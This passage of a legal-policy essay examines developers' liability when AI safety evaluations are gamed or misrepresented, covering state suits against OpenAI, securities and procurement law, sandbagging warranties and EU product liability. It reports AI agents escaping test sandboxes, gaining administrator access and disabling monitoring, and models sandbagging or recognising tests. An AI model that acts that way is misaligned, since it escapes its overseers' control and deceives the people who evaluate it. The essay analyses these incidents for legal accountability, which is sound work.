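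Deception law works less well against a developer that conceals a dangerous capability. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets probably wouldn't cancel on learning that the model has dangerous capabilities in biology, so a lie about them may not be material to that customer. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. But that standard also refers to consumers, and most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be the developer's customers.

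### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. California also alleges that similar attacks were discovered later, including some on foreign governments' health databases, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

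California says OpenAI made misleading statements about how it tests its models. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments strong enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts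 and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it treats a practice as "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. The maximum penalty is normally $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A penalty of that size would be enough to deter the company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $50 million and had a 20% chance of paying.

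The other ground is public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The state doesn't have to show that anyone believed a false statement, which makes nuisance useful when the victims had no dealings with the developer. But it is hard to predict when courts will accept the claim. In 2017 a California appeals court applied nuisance to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing.

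If California wins its case against OpenAI, a developer could be liable for misleading assurances about its testing even when it reports its results honestly. The models tried to cheat, but the state does not accuse OpenAI of publishing a false score, so gamed tests are not the main issue in the case.

Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may respond by publishing less. A court could reduce this effect by treating candid disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

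### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes ten claims against OpenAI, nine of which also name Sam Altman, its chief executive. Most of the complaint alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, advised people who went on to kill, given bad medical advice and made teenagers dependent on it. These allegations are also unproved. In October, OpenAI responded to such suits from at least eight states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

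A few paragraphs of Florida's complaint concern testing. Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a rival Google release and cut safety testing from months to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Florida also alleges that in 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when the panel had not approved all of them.

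Florida alleges, among other deceptions, that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as going through adequate safety testing. That comes close to one kind of gaming, in which a developer puts too little effort into eliciting a model's capabilities and presents the result as a proper evaluation. Florida does not allege that OpenAI altered a score or hid a capability from testers. Much of its account of the testing comes from press reports, and it will need witnesses or internal records to prove that account.

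The allegation that Altman overruled his staff also matters for his personal liability, because Florida's consumer protection act requires direct participation, at least as a state appeals court read it in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008). The officer doctrine in food and drug law is broader and can hold managers liable for violations they took no part in. The Florida act allows fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Altman is named in every claim except fraudulent misrepresentation, which concerns the company's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

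A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for an order to halt OpenAI's model development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court seems not to have ruled on that request yet.

### The FTC's inquiry

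The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks from their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). It then demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

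Despite its inquiry, the FTC has not publicly alleged that either company gamed a test. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems at least as worried that AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out, a view Walker reports. A developer could further that aim by deliberately making its models look more dangerous in tests than they are, which would be just as misleading as making them look safer.

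### Investors

A developer that lies about a safety test may also mislead the people who buy its shares. Under the main federal rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, a private investor has to prove that

- the company made a materially false or misleading statement;
- it did so intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly;
- the investor relied on the statement in buying or selling; and
- the investor lost money because of it.

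Hiding a dangerous capability fits more easily under securities law than under consumer law, because investors care whether a government might force the model off the market, even if they don't care what it can do in biology. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts also presume that investors relied on the market price, which reflects the company's public statements.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, though a half-truth does. Investors would therefore find it hard to sue a developer on this ground if it published no results, and easier if it published only the good ones.

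If a company worth $500 billion loses 5% of its value when the public learns that it gamed a safety evaluation, investors who bought at the inflated price could claim part of the $25 billion loss.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has so far focused on companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases. They alleged that overseas workers completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

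Those cases are about whether the technology worked, so Boeing is a better precedent for claims about safety. In 2022 it agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges over its statements after the first 737 MAX crash. The SEC alleged that Boeing had assured the public the aircraft was safe while knowing that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety issue. The SEC can bring some charges for negligence alone, which private investors generally cannot.

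Companies selling shares to the public for the first time face a stricter rule. They are liable to buyers for material falsehoods in the registration statement, even if they made an honest mistake. Phrasing a safety claim as an opinion does not always protect the company, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. "We believe our models are safe" could be misleading if the company knew that its models recognised the tests.

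Investors may find it easier than users to prove fraud because executives often make promises directly to investors. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

### Government buyers

The False Claims Act applies when someone knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or uses a false record to support one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer that avoided finding out whether its claims were true faces more risk here than under the FDCA felony. A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Suppose an agency pays $200 million for a model that is worth only $100 million to the agency because the evaluation was gamed. The company would owe $300 million,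 three times the agency's $100 million loss, before penalties.

The closest precedent is the case of Sapa Profiles, an aluminium maker in Oregon whose staff falsified certificates for thousands of strength tests over 19 years. They changed failing results to passing ones, and sometimes ran the testing machines too fast or cut the samples incorrectly. NASA blamed the company's parts for two failed satellite launches that cost more than $700 million. In 2019 Sapa's parent company agreed to pay $46 million to settle criminal charges and civil claims, including claims under the False Claims Act. Running the machines too fast resembles weak elicitation in an AI evaluation, because the test takes place but cannot measure what it is supposed to measure.

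Under the act, a whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dinesh Thakur received such a share of the Ranbaxy settlement. SB 53 protects employees who report a gamed test but doesn't offer them a financial reward.

The act requires a claim for money, so a developer that cheated in a free, voluntary test by CAISI would not violate it unless the developer used the result to sell something to the government. The lie must also be material to payment. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was immaterial. An agency that depends on a model may well keep paying, which would help the developer's defence.

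### A warranty against sandbagging

Businesses that buy AI can ask the developer for a warranty instead of relying on fraud law. If the model lacks a property that the developer warranted, the customer can usually claim compensation without proving that anyone lied.

Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley proposed such a warranty in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*. As the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it, the developer would state that it

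- has taken no step in development that "induces, enables or permits" sandbagging;
- has not become aware, from its own testing or from anyone else, that the model has engaged in sandbagging or is capable of it;
- has not deployed a model that engages in sandbagging; and
- has reasonable safeguards to detect, investigate and correct it.

A seller normally gives a warranty because it knows more about the product than the buyer does. If a model deliberately underperforms on evaluations without being prompted to, both the seller and the buyer may be misled about its abilities. The proposal's defenders can answer that warranties also decide who pays for a loss that neither side foresaw.

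Gilbert + Tobin object that no developer of an advanced model could honestly sign, because every such model can sandbag. They cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 99% on multiplication when it would lose the skill for a low score, and 34% when it would lose the skill for a high one. In another, special training reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

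The objection is right about the wording. OpenAI, for example, already knows that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag, so it could not truthfully make the second promise. The objection is weaker against the promise of reasonable safeguards, which a careful developer could make. The first promise would also work if it covered only deliberate conduct, such as training or instructing the model to underperform.

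The law firm Reed Smith suggests a more practical version for companies buying an AI business. The seller states that it has not trained or instructed its systems to misrepresent their abilities in evaluations, and that they contain no mechanism, planted or emergent, likely to detect tests and change behaviour in a way that undermines the assessment. The second statement would be as hard to sign as the one Gilbert + Tobin criticise, but the seller would also list known anomalies, test findings and safety incidents in a schedule attached to the contract. A seller that knows of a problem can then sign truthfully by disclosing it.

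The buyer would also get to run its own adversarial tests before the deal closes. Depending on the result, it could demand repairs, a lower price or the right to withdraw. Reed Smith recommends holding back part of the price for 18 to 24 months to cover AI risks discovered later. The tests and the holdback are probably the most useful terms, since they give the buyer evidence before it commits and some financial protection if problems appear afterward.

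Ordinary customers have much less bargaining power. Under standard terms, developers usually supply a model "as is" and cap compensation at a modest sum. Gilbert + Tobin report that later training weakened the protection against covert behaviour, so customers who retrain a model create a further problem. A sensible warranty would cover the model as delivered and require a new test after any substantial retraining.

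### Would an honest test have prevented the injury?

A person hurt by a model may never have seen its test results. To win a negligence claim, that person has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Gaming a safety evaluation would be strong evidence of a breach, but causation would be much harder to prove.

Suppose a developer hides its model's knowledge of biology and a criminal later uses the model to make a toxin. The victim must show that it is more likely than not that an honest test would have prevented the attack. That requires three things to be true: the honest test would have revealed the danger, the developer would have acted on it, and its action would have stopped this criminal. If each has an 80% chance given the one before, the combined chance is

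0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%,

which is just enough. At 70% each it is 34%, and the victim loses. Jurors do not usually multiply probabilities like this, but the defence would certainly attack each step. It would say that the criminal could have used another model, or found the same information in a library.

The victim would have some good answers. Developers do sometimes act on bad results. Walker reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model performed poorly in safety testing. The criminal's role in the attack would not necessarily excuse the developer either, because the weapons test shows that the developer foresaw this kind of misuse.

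Courts could also ease the burden of proof on plaintiffs. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody could say whether a lifeguard would have saved them, partly because no lifeguard was there to see what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A developer that games a safety test similarly destroys the best evidence of what an honest test would have found, so shifting the burden to the developer would also be fair.

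Product liability avoids part of this problem because victims have to connect their injury to a defect in the model, but need not mention the test. Under the two common definitions in Florida's complaint, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced them. Florida argues that OpenAI could have listened to its scientists and done more safety testing, but testing is not a design, so the state would still have to identify what a better-tested ChatGPT would have done differently.

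The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only as far as it concerned the app's design. Even where product liability applies, evidence that a developer gamed safety evaluations would still help the claimant, because it may justify punitive damages and undermines the defence that the model passed every test.

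*Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes two other possible routes to liability. The law holds people who carry out unusual and highly dangerous activities strictly liable for foreseeable harm. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and courts might extend this to AI agents acting for a company. Under either route, the victim would not have to argue about the quality of the test, but a court would have to be willing to set a new precedent.

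### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses.

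The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that builds a defective model into its app can be liable along with the model's developer. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company or the developer owes the victim.

The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer with incriminating test logs would therefore have to produce them or face that presumption.

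A developer that never kept logs has nothing to disclose, so this presumption may not affect it. Another presumption might, because the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant could argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models is such a requirement, though no court has decided this.

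The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would protect a careful developer if no available test revealed the defect, but not a developer that knew about the defect and hid it.

### When the regulator is the one deceived

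A new federal regulator might make some American claims harder. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said bone screws implanted in their spines had injured them. The FDA had twice refused to clear the manufacturer's device for use in the spine. The manufacturer then obtained clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs, with help from a consultant, Buckman. The patients sued Buckman under state law, alleging that it had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would not have reached the market without the lie.

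The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and needs discretion in using them. The court worried that if juries in 50 states could re-examine what applicants had told the agency, companies would protect themselves by sending the agency large amounts of unnecessary information. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case would be different if the FDA itself had found fraud and acted on it.

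*Buckman* currently poses little obstacle to AI claims because no federal agency has to approve a model before release. If Congress introduced premarket approval, a developer that cheated on the regulator's test could argue that only the regulator may punish it. Injured people could probably still sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a patient who had lost an arm to sue over a drug's label even though the FDA had approved the label.

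The worst arrangement would be a law that gave approved models immunity from state claims, because a developer could game the test, win approval and then use the approval to defeat its victims' claims. Michigan gave approved drugs roughly this immunity in 1995, with an exception for approval obtained by fraud. Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether *Buckman* prevented patients from using the exception, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008.

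Congress could prevent this by stating that injured people may sue a developer that deceived the regulator. A general clause preserving state law might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that such a clause does not save state claims that conflict with federal policy. If legislators also worried that juries would second-guess the regulator, they could adopt Stevens's idea and allow these suits only after the regulator had found fraud. Victims would then depend on the regulator to discover the deception, so the law should also let them request an investigation and require the regulator to respond by a fixed date.
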